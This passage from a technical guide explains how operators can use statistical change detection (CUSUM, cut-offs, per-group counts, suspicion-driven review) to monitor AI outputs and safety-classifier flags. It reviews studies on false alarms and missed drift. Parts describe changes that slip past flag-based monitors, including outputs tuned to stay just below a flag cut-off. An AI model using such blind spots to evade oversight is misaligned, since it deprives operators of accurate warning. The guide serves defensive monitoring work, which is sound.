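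Anchors can't show whether the users have changed. To check this, the operator can send the system the same prompts every day, much like the paired audit by Richter and colleagues. If flags rise on live traffic but the anchors and the fixed prompts show no change, a change in the users is the most likely cause, though the rise may still matter.

Separating the traffic by topic helps with both problems. When Li made the system worse in a single topic, separate monitors for each topic detected the change, but monitors that each tracked one quality measure across all topics never detected it at any of three sampling rates.

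### Flags that arrive together

Flags cluster in practice, but the false-alarm calculations assume that they occur independently. A user whose request fails may send it again, a long conversation may stay on a sensitive subject, and an AI agent that makes a mistake may repeat it at every step.

With an alarm level of 10.1, the CUSUM that looks for a rise in the flag rate from 1% to 2% gives one false alarm per ten million independent outputs. In an extreme case of dependence, flags always come in pairs, one right after the other, while the overall flag rate stays at 1%. Each pair raises the sum by twice as much as a single flag, and pairs come half as often. Dividing the sum by two gives the original process running at half speed with an alarm level of 5.05. More generally, if flags come in groups of k, an alarm level of h protects against false alarms only as well as a level of h/k does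 when outputs are independent.

Because the mean time to false alarm grows exponentially with the alarm level, the effect is severe.

| How flags arrive | Mean time to false alarm | At 100,000 outputs a day | Delay for a doubled flag rate, counting each group once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singly | 10,000,000 outputs | every 100 days | 2,400 outputs |
| In pairs | 124,000 outputs | about every 30 hours | 4,500 outputs |
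| In fives | 10,000 outputs | about ten times a day | 10,000 outputs |

The last column shows the simplest remedy, which is to count each group as one event and reset the alarm level to allow one false alarm per ten million outputs. Detection takes longer than with independent flags because the second flag in a pair adds no new evidence.

An operator can give each conversation or agent run a single flag if any of its outputs is flagged. Conversations are more nearly independent than the outputs within them, although a busy user may have many conversations, in which case it is better to count users. However, longer conversations have more chances to get a false flag. With a 1% false-flag rate per message and independent mistakes, about 10% of ten-message conversations have at least one false flag, compared with about 18% of twenty-message ones. A change in conversation length would then look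 like a change in the model. Choosing one output at random from each conversation avoids this but ignores the others.

Another remedy is to keep every flag and set the alarm level from real traffic. The operator cuts a quiet period of past traffic into blocks, shuffles the blocks, joins them into long artificial streams and finds the alarm level that gives an acceptable number of false alarms. Shuffling whole blocks instead of single outputs preserves the clusters, provided each block is longer than a typical cluster. The operator also needs many blocks, because streams built from the same few days contain only the clusters that occurred on those days. For very rare false alarms, the operator can measure the mean time to a false alarm at several lower alarm levels and extrapolate, since its logarithm grows roughly linearly with the alarm level.

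### Alarms on unchanged data

A monitor may fail in a trial because the record contained too little evidence for any monitor to succeed, or because its alarm was badly set. Several trials from 2026 can be used to distinguish between these causes.

False alarms on unchanged data usually come from the alarm setting. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five common detectors for 30 simulated days on census records with 14 features each. Every day's batch came from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. The population stability index (PSI), a measure used in credit scoring, compares two histograms, and a value above 0.2 conventionally counts as a change. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 days with 100, on about 12 with 150, on fewer than two with 200, and on none with 300 or more.

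Batch size explains much of this. With ten bins and unchanged data, the PSI of a batch of n records averages roughly 9/n, which is 0.045 for 200 records but 0.18 for 50, just below the conventional limit of 0.2. That limit is the same for every batch size, and one that depended on n would remove most of the false alarms.

The other four detectors mostly gave false alarms on less than one day in 30, but these rates should be treated with some caution. Three of the detectors are statistical tests that Singh ran at the 5% level, which should produce about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days even on a single feature, so the actual alarm rule may have been stricter than the stated one. Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction, which tightens the level to allow for many features, substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it.

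A detector can also be useless despite having few false alarms. When Singh gradually shifted the ages in the data by up to 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90% of the days after the shift began. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, had almost no false alarms but detected none of the shifts.

Li's trials included a rolling significance test at the 5% level, repeated after every new observation, which Li describes as standard industry practice. It gave a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in the other. This is the optional stopping problem. Li also calibrated a conventional change detector on 60 unchanged streams. It kept false alarms to 8% and 3%, but detected the more lenient judge in only 8% and 40% of runs. Li's betting test detected it in 97% and 83% of runs on the same observations, so they contained enough evidence to detect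 the change.

### The monitor that always raised an alarm

Sandoval and Topcu compared three monitors on traffic that passed through Llama-Guard-3. In 100 streams, harmful material of a new kind appeared after 2,000 clean items and made up a growing share of the next 19,000, reaching 30% at the end. Another 90 streams had no change. They calibrated all three monitors to allow a 30% chance of a false alarm per stream.

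| Monitor | Attacks detected | Typical share of attack items at the alarm | False alarms on unchanged streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and Topcu's own, which counts verdicts that are probably wrong | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |
| ATC, which counts items with confidence below a cut-off | – | – | 90 of 90 |

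The ATC monitor is the closest of the three to the earlier flag monitors. It flagged low-confidence items, which made up 6.1% of the calibration traffic and 7.3% of the later, unchanged traffic. This rise provides about 0.0012 nats per item, or about 23 nats over 19,000 items, more than enough for an alarm even at our standard of one per ten million. Because the baseline was wrong, the monitor correctly detected a difference in flag rate even though the traffic had not changed.

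This is the baseline estimation error discussed earlier, and better calibration can reduce it. In a sample of 2,000, a gap between 6.1% and 7.3% is about 2.2 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Sandoval and Topcu also tried a stricter allowance of 5% per stream. When they treated the estimated baseline as exact, ATC still gave 87 false alarms in 90 streams. When they set the alarm level by replaying the early traffic many times and allowing for uncertainty in the baseline, ATC gave 8. The 90 streams were repeated draws from one body of traffic, so a single unlucky baseline could affect them all. This makes the result much weaker evidence than results from 90 separate deployments would be.

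The two successful monitors were also allowed more false alarms than operators of a real service would accept. Sandoval and Topcu's monitor gave false alarms on 16% of streams, or roughly one per 110,000 items, which would be about one a day for our larger service. Limiting it to one false alarm per ten million items would make it slower to detect real changes.

In another experiment, they introduced several kinds of attack one after another and retrained part of the system after each alarm. They then added the earlier attacks to the baseline. In two of the five sequences, the last attack never raised an alarm. By then, earlier attacks made up more than 40% of the baseline traffic. Without an alarm, nobody labelled the traffic, so the operator could not have found out whether the missed attack was harmful.

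### One conversation is a short record

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tried to detect falling accuracy within single conversations. In each conversation, a model tracked something such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses and answered one question per turn for 100 turns. A program calculated the right answers, so every turn gave an exact binary result. Three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, each had 30 conversations. In 18 of these the questions became harder at a scheduled point, and in the other 12 the difficulty stayed the same.

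When the models could see the whole conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within 20 turns, even when the questions didn't get harder. Şenol had planned to use the conversations of constant difficulty as examples of normal behaviour, but they contained the same drop. Most settings for monitoring accuracy couldn't meet the 5% false-alarm target at any alarm level. Measures that didn't require knowing the correct answers caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes within 33 turns, and some moved in the wrong direction. For example, GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers to the same question became more alike in wording as its accuracy fell to 8%.

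Şenol then removed the collapse by giving the models a correct summary of the situation at each turn instead of the conversation, so that only the scheduled changes remained. A CUSUM on accuracy, with rules developed on GPT-4o-mini, detected 6 of 18 changes in Llama-3 and 1 of 18 in Gemma within 33 turns. A rule based on the logical coherence of the answers signalled in 11 of the 18 changed conversations for Llama-3 and 16 of the 18 for Gemma, but also in 6 and 3 of the 12 unchanged ones, respectively.

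Part of this failure comes from the monitor's design. It averaged accuracy over 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some of the changes came at turn 34. Şenol later tested a CUSUM without this restriction, but settings from GPT-4o-mini still didn't carry over to Llama-3. With those settings, the CUSUM detected 14 of the 18 changes in Llama-3 but also gave false alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanged conversations.

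The rest is due to the limited information in the signal. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and the operator accepts a false alarm in 5% of conversations, or about one per 2,000 turns. By our corrected formula, a CUSUM tuned in advance to the size of the change needs about 22 turns on average to detect a drop of 30 percentage points, 41 for a drop of 20 and 108 for a drop of 10. The scheduled changes reduced accuracy by 10 to 30 points, so a better monitor could have caught the largest drops within 33 turns, but no monitor could reliably catch the smallest ones in a single conversation.

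Şenol reaches a similar conclusion by calculating the smallest drop that the average of a 20-turn window can detect with 80% probability. With a single test, that drop is about 24 points for one conversation, 10 for six and 5 for 18. Dividing the 5% false-alarm allowance among 67 tests raises these figures to 38, 15 and 9 points. They rise further because answers within a conversation tend to be right or wrong together.

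Combining conversations is therefore the natural remedy. When Şenol combined six at a time, a CUSUM detected all three types of scheduled change in both Llama-3 and Gemma. But that left only two unchanged groups for each model, and one of the four gave a false alarm. Even for a model with no false alarms in its two groups, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is no higher than 5% requires at least 59 independent unchanged streams with no alarms, and few published trials have that many.

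### The changes that drop out of the average

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested a CUSUM on simulated patients. A medical model predicted one of 16 conditions, and the monitor tracked the difference in the model's error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those with public insurance or none. Each of the 48 runs had 40 windows of 1,200 patients. At window 20, they made the model miss more cases in the disadvantaged group. They set the alarm level at four, six or eight times the standard deviation of the difference during eight baseline windows.

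The third column of the table gives the average delay as researchers usually report it, using only the runs where the monitor detected the change. The fourth counts each missed run as a delay of 20 windows, roughly the time left in the run. This understates the true delay, because the monitor might have needed far longer.

| Alarm level | Changes detected | Average delay in detected runs | Average delay with missed runs counted as 20 | False alarms |
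|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 4.2 windows | 59 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 5.4 windows | 27 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 6.4 windows | 11 |

At the middle setting, about 3,000 patients pass through the faulty model before an alarm, based on the average delay of 2.5 windows. Counting the missed runs raises this to at least 6,500. The monitor missed seven changes at all three alarm levels, so the usual average excludes them. Roy and colleagues point out that this average understates how much a strict alarm level delays detection. The average could even fall as the alarm level rises, if the monitor stops detecting the changes it used to detect slowly.

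The errors were also very unevenly distributed. Roy and colleagues generated three sets of simulated patients for each condition, one from each of three random seeds. At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one seed, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. Hardly any population had both kinds of error, although the overall figures look like a trade-off between them. The seed with most of the missed changes had the noisiest baseline, so the rule set the highest alarm level where the change was hardest to see.

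This is partly a calibration fault, because a standard deviation estimated from eight windows has an error of about a quarter of its value. A longer baseline from the population where the monitor will run would help, but it wouldn't remove the noise in each window. About 360 of the 1,200 patients belong to the disadvantaged group, and perhaps 100 of those have the condition, so the measured hit rate varies by about five percentage points by chance. That is close to the variation the researchers observed before the change.

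A more informative report would give the false-alarm rate and the share of all changes detected by a fixed deadline. For a hospital that could tolerate 6,000 patients passing through a faulty model, that deadline would be five windows. Changes that the monitor never detects would lower the share detected.

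## Changes that leave the flag rate alone, and monitors built to catch them

A monitor with a long record and a well-chosen alarm level can still miss a change that does not affect the flag rate. If an output is as likely to be flagged after the change as before it, every output, flagged or not, has a likelihood ratio of 1. The KL divergence D is then zero, so log T / D has no finite value. If the flags are also independent, any rule that uses only flags will raise alarms purely by chance, as often as it would with no change.

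### How a change can cancel out

The simplest case is Xie and Cardone's example of normal scores whose mean stays at 0 while their variance changes, which a cut-off at 0 cannot detect. Cut-offs away from 0 respond to changes in variance, but there is always some other change they cannot detect. For example, a cut-off at 2.33 cannot detect a 20% rise in the standard deviation combined with a fall of 0.47 in the mean. The flag rate stays at 1%, but scores above 4 become about three times as common. A monitor using the full scores would detect this change after about 110 outputs.

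Outputs can also change without crossing the cut-off. Suppose that 1% of outputs are flagged and a tenth of those are severe, for example because they contain working instructions for a weapon. If the severe share rose to half while the total stayed at 1%, the flags alone would not reveal the change. A monitor that also recorded which flagged outputs were severe would need about 3,200 outputs to detect it, only about 32 of them flagged. Below the cut-off, the share of scores between 1 and 2.33 could double from 15% to 30%, perhaps because someone had tuned the model's answers to stay just short of a flag. A second cut-off at 1 would reveal this after about 230 outputs.

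In a third case, the change affects two groups of users in opposite directions. Each group sends half the traffic and starts with a flag rate of 1%. The rate rises to 2% in one group and falls to zero in the other, so the average is still 1%. If the groups' outputs arrive in random order, the combined stream of flags has the same distribution as before. If flags are counted separately for each group, a monitor tuned to this pair of changes needs about 2,300 outputs in total to detect them. Two monitors, each tuned only to a doubling, need about 8,600. Most of the evidence comes from the group whose flags have stopped. Operators may not think to watch that group, although a classifier that no longer works in one language would make one group's flags stop in this way.

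Exact cancellation is unlikely, but near-cancellation is almost as hard to detect. If the first group sends 60% of the traffic instead of half, the combined rate rises to 1.2%, and detection takes about 85,000 outputs by the simple formula. If the combined rate were 1.01%, ten million outputs would provide only about 5 nats of evidence.

A check has the same problem in an extreme form when nothing ever fails it. Researchers at the bank Santander simulated such a check in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026). In the simulation, 200 automated components decided on loans for two groups of applicants who were equally creditworthy. One group had thin credit records, so the estimates of its creditworthiness were noisier, and each component marked applicants down for uncertainty. The local check tested only whether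 applicants with the same marked-down score got the same decision, and every decision passed. Meanwhile, the components began to mark applicants down more heavily for uncertainty, and the gap in approval rates between the groups rose from 5 to 41 percentage points. A second version measured the gap directly and restricted the components when it grew, which held the gap at 5.2 points. That version had immediate, exact measurements of the gap, which a real bank would not have.

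### Two comparisons that favoured the richer signal

The same researchers compared two monitors on simulated agents that chose among eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited. At each step, both monitors received the same 400 decisions. One tracked the share of prohibited actions. The other compared the shares of all eight kinds with a fixed expected distribution, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the distance between distributions. Each monitor's alarm level allowed false alarms in at most 5% of episodes without drift.

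The monitor of all eight kinds of action raised its alarm a median of 65 steps before prohibited actions passed 10% of the total, compared with 12 steps for the simple count of prohibited actions. But in the first of the drift's two phases, which lasted 70 steps, the agents changed only how often they chose the various permitted actions, so the simple count contained no evidence of the drift. The experiment's design therefore gave the richer monitor 70 more steps in which to detect the drift, and its median warning came 53 steps earlier.

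De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues claim only that such a monitor gives earlier warning when drift begins among permitted actions. In their simulation, both monitors eventually separated drifted from clean episodes perfectly. The simulation left out the main drawback of the richer signal, which is that users of a real service may switch from one permitted action to another for harmless reasons, and the monitor would raise an alarm then too. It would also miss the changes in the two groups that cancel each other out, unless it counted the groups separately.

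The second comparison, in Hafez, Reid and Nazeri's *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026), used trained agents instead of invented distributions. It took 21 agents trained to make a simulated two-legged robot run and disturbed each in eight ways, such as adding noise to its sensors, pushing the robot or increasing gravity by 10%, which gave 168 trials. One monitor used the agent's reward, which depends mainly on the robot's speed. The other measured how well the agent's observations and actions predicted what it observed next, as a share of the total uncertainty in all three. It also tracked three related quantities.

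A signal counted as detecting a disturbance if it moved more than three standard deviations from its earlier average. By this rule, the interaction monitor detected 89.3% of disturbances, with a median delay of 42 windows, or roughly two runs of the robot. Reward detected 44.0%, with a median delay of 184 windows, or roughly nine runs. Since reward missed more than half the disturbances, its median can only cover the ones it detected.

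Under this rule, the interaction monitor had four chances to detect each disturbance, while reward had only one. Each of the four measures alone detected between 69% and 73% of disturbances, so pooling them accounted for about a third of the 45-point lead. A single crossing in any of about 700 later windows counted as a detection, and Hafez and colleagues ran no separate test for false positives. Many of these windows overlap, but the later part of each trial has room for about 120 that don't. A normally distributed measure that had not changed would cross the limit at least once in those 120 windows about 28% of the time. The chance is higher with the overlapping windows or with four measures, so some of the 89.3% could be chance crossings.

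Some of the disturbances that reward missed may also not have warranted an alarm. If an agent compensates for 1% sensor noise and runs as fast as before, an operator who cares about speed has no reason to want an alarm.

A finer record does not help if the measurement itself is uninformative. In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) built a hardware monitor for an image classifier that checks eight quantities, such as the largest activation in one layer and the classifier's confidence. It flags an image if any of them leaves its normal range, and the ranges were set to flag about 1% of normal images. Over successive images, the monitor reliably detected damage to the classifier's weights that made it less accurate, while harmless damage left the flag rate near its baseline, as intended. But it mostly could not distinguish unfamiliar images, or images altered to fool the classifier, from normal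 ones. The hardware's compact encoding gave exactly the same decisions as the unrounded ranges, so the evidence was missing from the eight quantities themselves.

### What to record, and what it costs

The easiest remedy is to add cut-offs. Flagging both very low and very high scores can detect a change in spread, and a few well-placed cut-offs recover most of the evidence about a general shift. But a monitor with three cut-offs measures only three proportions, so it can't detect a change that leaves all three the same. Each extra cut-off also needs its own baseline and a guess about how a change would affect its flag rate.

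Counting by group leaves each monitor with less traffic, but it can detect a change in one group much sooner. Suppose an operator divides outputs into 50 equally common topics, and the flag rate doubles from 1% to 2% in one of them. The overall rate rises to 1.02%, and a combined monitor would need about 8 million outputs to detect that, or 80 days for the larger service. With 50 separate monitors, and the alarm level raised by log 50 to allow for their number, the affected topic's monitor needs about 5,100 of its own outputs, which arrive in about two and a half days. As with the separate servers, a combined monitor is better for a change that affects every topic, so an operator benefits from running both. The operator also has to know each output's group, which may require storing facts about users that a privacy agreement forbids it to keep.

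Neither remedy works for a change that nobody thought of. To detect such a change, the operator can keep the text and scores of a random sample of outputs. A 1% sample makes every delay a hundred times longer than with full records. A doubled variance would take about 10,500 outputs to detect instead of 105. That is only two and a half hours at 100,000 outputs a day, but the rise in severe outputs would take 320,000 outputs, or more than three days. Keeping every flagged output as well as 1% of the rest reduces the delay for severe outputs to 3,200 outputs, the same as with full records. The larger service would then store about 2,000 texts a day. The sample is also the only one of these records that someone can re-examine later with a better classifier.

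Fixed test prompts protect against changes in the mix of users, as they did in the paired audits. They also help when the cut-off is too high to detect a general shift. The operator can choose prompts whose answers are flagged about half the time, which has the same effect as moving the cut-off to the middle of the distribution. If the model's scores on those prompts shift by half a standard deviation, detection takes about 214 test outputs instead of 912 ordinary ones. The prompts cost money to run, and they can reveal only changes that affect the cases they cover. To detect the opposite changes in the two groups, the operator would need to use prompts typical of each group and count each group's flags separately.

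### Reviewing more when suspicion rises

Careful review by a person or a large model is often the most informative signal, but it is too expensive to apply to every output. If reviewers check outputs at random, most of the review budget is spent while nothing is wrong. In *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control*, Banerjee and Veeravalli (2011) studied a monitor that decides after each output whether to examine the next one.

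Their monitor uses Shiryaev's probability p that the change has already happened. Like Shiryaev's, it raises an alarm when p passes an upper threshold, but it examines an output only while p is above a lower threshold. Each time it skips an output, p still rises a little because the change might have happened in the meantime, so the monitor eventually starts examining outputs again.

In one of their examples, the mean score may rise by 0.75, and the chance of a change at each step is 5%. A false alarm carries the same penalty as 50 steps of delay, and each observation before the change carries the same penalty as half a step. The best thresholds for p are then about 0.31 and 0.88. Starting from p = 0, the monitor skips eight outputs before p passes the lower threshold. If the ninth output scores −1, p drops to 0.17 and the monitor skips four more. If it scores 2, p rises to 0.67 and the monitor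 keeps examining outputs.

In Banerjee and Veeravalli's simulations of a shift of one standard deviation, the two-threshold policy used up to 25% fewer observations before the change than Shiryaev's rule, with about the same delay. Accepting 10% more delay reduced those observations by up to 70%. The policy did much better than tossing a coin to decide whether to observe each output, except when changes were very frequent. Two thresholds are not always optimal, but the exceptions they found had unrealistically frequent changes. For practical limits on false alarms and reviews, the operator can set the upper threshold from the false-alarm limit alone and the lower one from the review budget.

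Few operators know the chance of a change at each step, so *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) adapts the policy to the CUSUM. While the sum is zero or more, the monitor works as usual. If the sum falls below zero, the monitor skips outputs instead of resetting the sum, and adds a fixed amount μ for each skipped output until the sum is back at zero. Stronger evidence that nothing has changed pushes the sum further down, so the monitor skips more outputs. The operator can keep the sum from falling below −h, so that the monitor never skips more than h/μ + 1 outputs in a row. As false alarms become rarer, the detection delay approaches that of the ordinary CUSUM.

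Wald's argument about average sums implies that the monitor examines about μ/(μ + D0) of outputs before a change, where D0 is the average evidence for the baseline per examined output. In the running example, D0 is 0.125 nats. The table gives our estimates of the delay for a change at a random moment, with the same alarm level throughout.

| Share of outputs reviewed before the change | μ | Delay, reviewing by suspicion | Delay, reviewing at random |
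|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | 104 | 104 |
| 10% | 0.014 | roughly 180 | 1,040 |
| 1% | 0.0013 | roughly 950 | 10,400 |

The saving is so large because the monitor reviews almost every output once the evidence starts to rise. That also makes the policy awkward for human reviewers, who would have to finish each review before the system produced many more outputs. A team used to reading 1% of the traffic would suddenly have to read nearly all of it. A large model acting as a judge is better suited to this work.

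Banerjee and Veeravalli also suggested using a detector that needs few resources to switch on sensors that need more. An operator could do this by starting full reviews whenever a CUSUM on ordinary flags passes a low threshold. This is a sensible way to confirm an alarm, but it can't find the changes described here. Those changes leave no evidence in the flags to start a review, so some reviews have to happen regardless of the flags.

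### From outputs to hours

An operator's average wait for an alarm, in hours, is the number of outputs needed divided by the number of outputs per hour, plus the time until the next check of the sum. If the checks come at regular intervals, that extra time averages half an interval, provided the program records whether the sum passed the alarm level between checks.

For a busy service, the wait before the sum is read can matter more than anything discussed so far. At 100,000 outputs a day, a flag with its cut-off at 0.4 reveals the shift of half a standard deviation in 2.3 minutes, and the full score does so in 1.5. If a program reads the sum once an hour, both delays grow by 30 minutes on average, and the full score's advantage hardly matters. At 500 outputs a day, the delays are about eight hours and five hours, so hourly checks make little difference. Detection also slows when traffic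 falls during the day. A doubled flag rate that takes 35 minutes to detect at average traffic takes well over two hours at night if traffic drops to a quarter of the average.

By contrast, when each check needs to collect its own evidence, as with test prompts, the operator has to wait until there is enough. An operator who runs 100 prompts a day and needs 2,400 will wait 24 days, however quickly anyone reads the results.

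Many engineers use a simple counting rule instead of a CUSUM. For example, they raise an alarm when two of the last three outputs are flagged. Sateesan and Dushku use a short sequential rule to combine flags for persistent faults, because each image a damaged classifier processes is another chance to detect the fault. The table gives the average number of outputs before an alarm under three such rules, assuming flags are independent.

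| Flag rate | Any flag | Two in three | Four in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (baseline) | 100 | 5,100 | 25 million |
| 2% | 50 | 1,300 | 1.6 million |
| 50% | 2 | 4.7 | 15 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

The two-in-three rule works well for a fault that causes most outputs to be flagged. It behaves almost like a CUSUM tuned to a rise in the flag rate from 1% to 50%, with an alarm level of about 7. However, it would raise about 20 false alarms a day on a large service, which is too many. The four-in-five rule meets our limit of one false alarm per ten million outputs and still detects a severe fault within a few outputs, but it is useless for detecting a doubled flag rate, which a CUSUM detects in 2,400 outputs.

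These rules are more useful for daily tests. Suppose an operator runs a daily audit with a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. If the operator acts on every positive, a false alarm occurs every 20 days on average, and a real change takes an average of 1.25 days to detect. Waiting for two positives in three days increases the average time between false alarms to about 225 days, while the average detection time rises only to about 2.6 days.

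### A design that starts from the tolerable delay

Operators should choose the maximum detection delay based on how much harm they can accept before an alarm. If the flag rate doubles from 1% to 2%, a delay of 3,000 outputs means about 30 extra flagged outputs, whether the system takes an hour or a month to produce the 3,000. Some harms don't accumulate like this. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that detection cannot substitute for preventing irreversible harm. They assume that a review cannot intercept the action that causes the harm. If that assumption holds, no delay is tolerable, and a change monitor is the wrong safeguard.

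Suppose 30 extra flagged outputs are acceptable, and the operator wants an alarm within an hour on average and at most one false alarm every 100 days. A program checks the sums every ten minutes, which uses up five minutes of the hour on average. With a single CUSUM on the flags above 2.33, the service needs about 60,000 outputs a day to meet these targets. The alarm level is 9.6, and the delay is about 2,270 outputs, or 54 minutes.

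That monitor would miss most of the changes described above, so the operator adds 12 others. One flags scores above 0.4 to detect a general shift, and another flags scores below −2 or above 2 to detect a change of spread. The other ten each detect a doubled flag rate in one of ten equal groups of customers. With 13 monitors sharing the false-alarm allowance, each may give only one false alarm in 1,300 days. This requires higher alarm levels, which delay detection, so the service now needs about 80,000 outputs a day to meet the one-hour target for detecting a doubled overall flag rate.

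| Monitor | Change it is tuned to | Alarm level | Outputs needed | Time at 80,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags above 2.33, all traffic | 1% to 2% | 12.4 | 3,000 | 54 minutes |
| Flags above 0.4, all traffic | 34% to 54% | 18.5 | 230 | 4 minutes |
| Flags outside ±2, all traffic | 4.6% to 15.7% | 18.5 | 205 | 4 minutes |
| Flags above 2.33, each group | 1% to 2% | 10.1 | 2,400 from the group | 7 hours |

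The two fast monitors use the safe alarm level, log T, because tuning it by simulation would save only a minute or so. The slower monitors use tuned levels, which save much more time. In practice the operator would set all the levels by replaying blocks of real traffic, since real flags cluster. Estimating one group's baseline flag rate from 250,000 outputs takes a month at 8,000 a day.

The one-hour target is an average. In about one case in twenty, detecting the doubled overall rate would take more than 5,600 outputs, or an hour and 40 minutes. An operator who wanted the alarm within an hour in 19 cases out of 20 would need about 150,000 outputs a day.

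At 80,000 outputs a day, the cut-off at 2.33 flags 800 for review. If reviewers can read only 80, the operator can give them the highest-scoring tenth without changing the cut-off used for monitoring. The reviewers' notes on severity would help to reveal changes among the flagged outputs. Keeping a random 1% of the unflagged outputs in full would help to reveal some of the changes that the 13 monitors miss.

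A service with 500 outputs a day can't meet the same target. It produces about 21 outputs an hour, and with one false alarm per 100 days, the flag rate would have to jump from 1% to about 23% to be detectable within an hour. Detecting a doubling would take about two days. To do better, the operator would have to add test prompts. A hundred an hour, chosen so that about half are flagged, would reveal a shift of half a standard deviation in less than two hours, but the operator would be running nearly five times as many test prompts as real ones.
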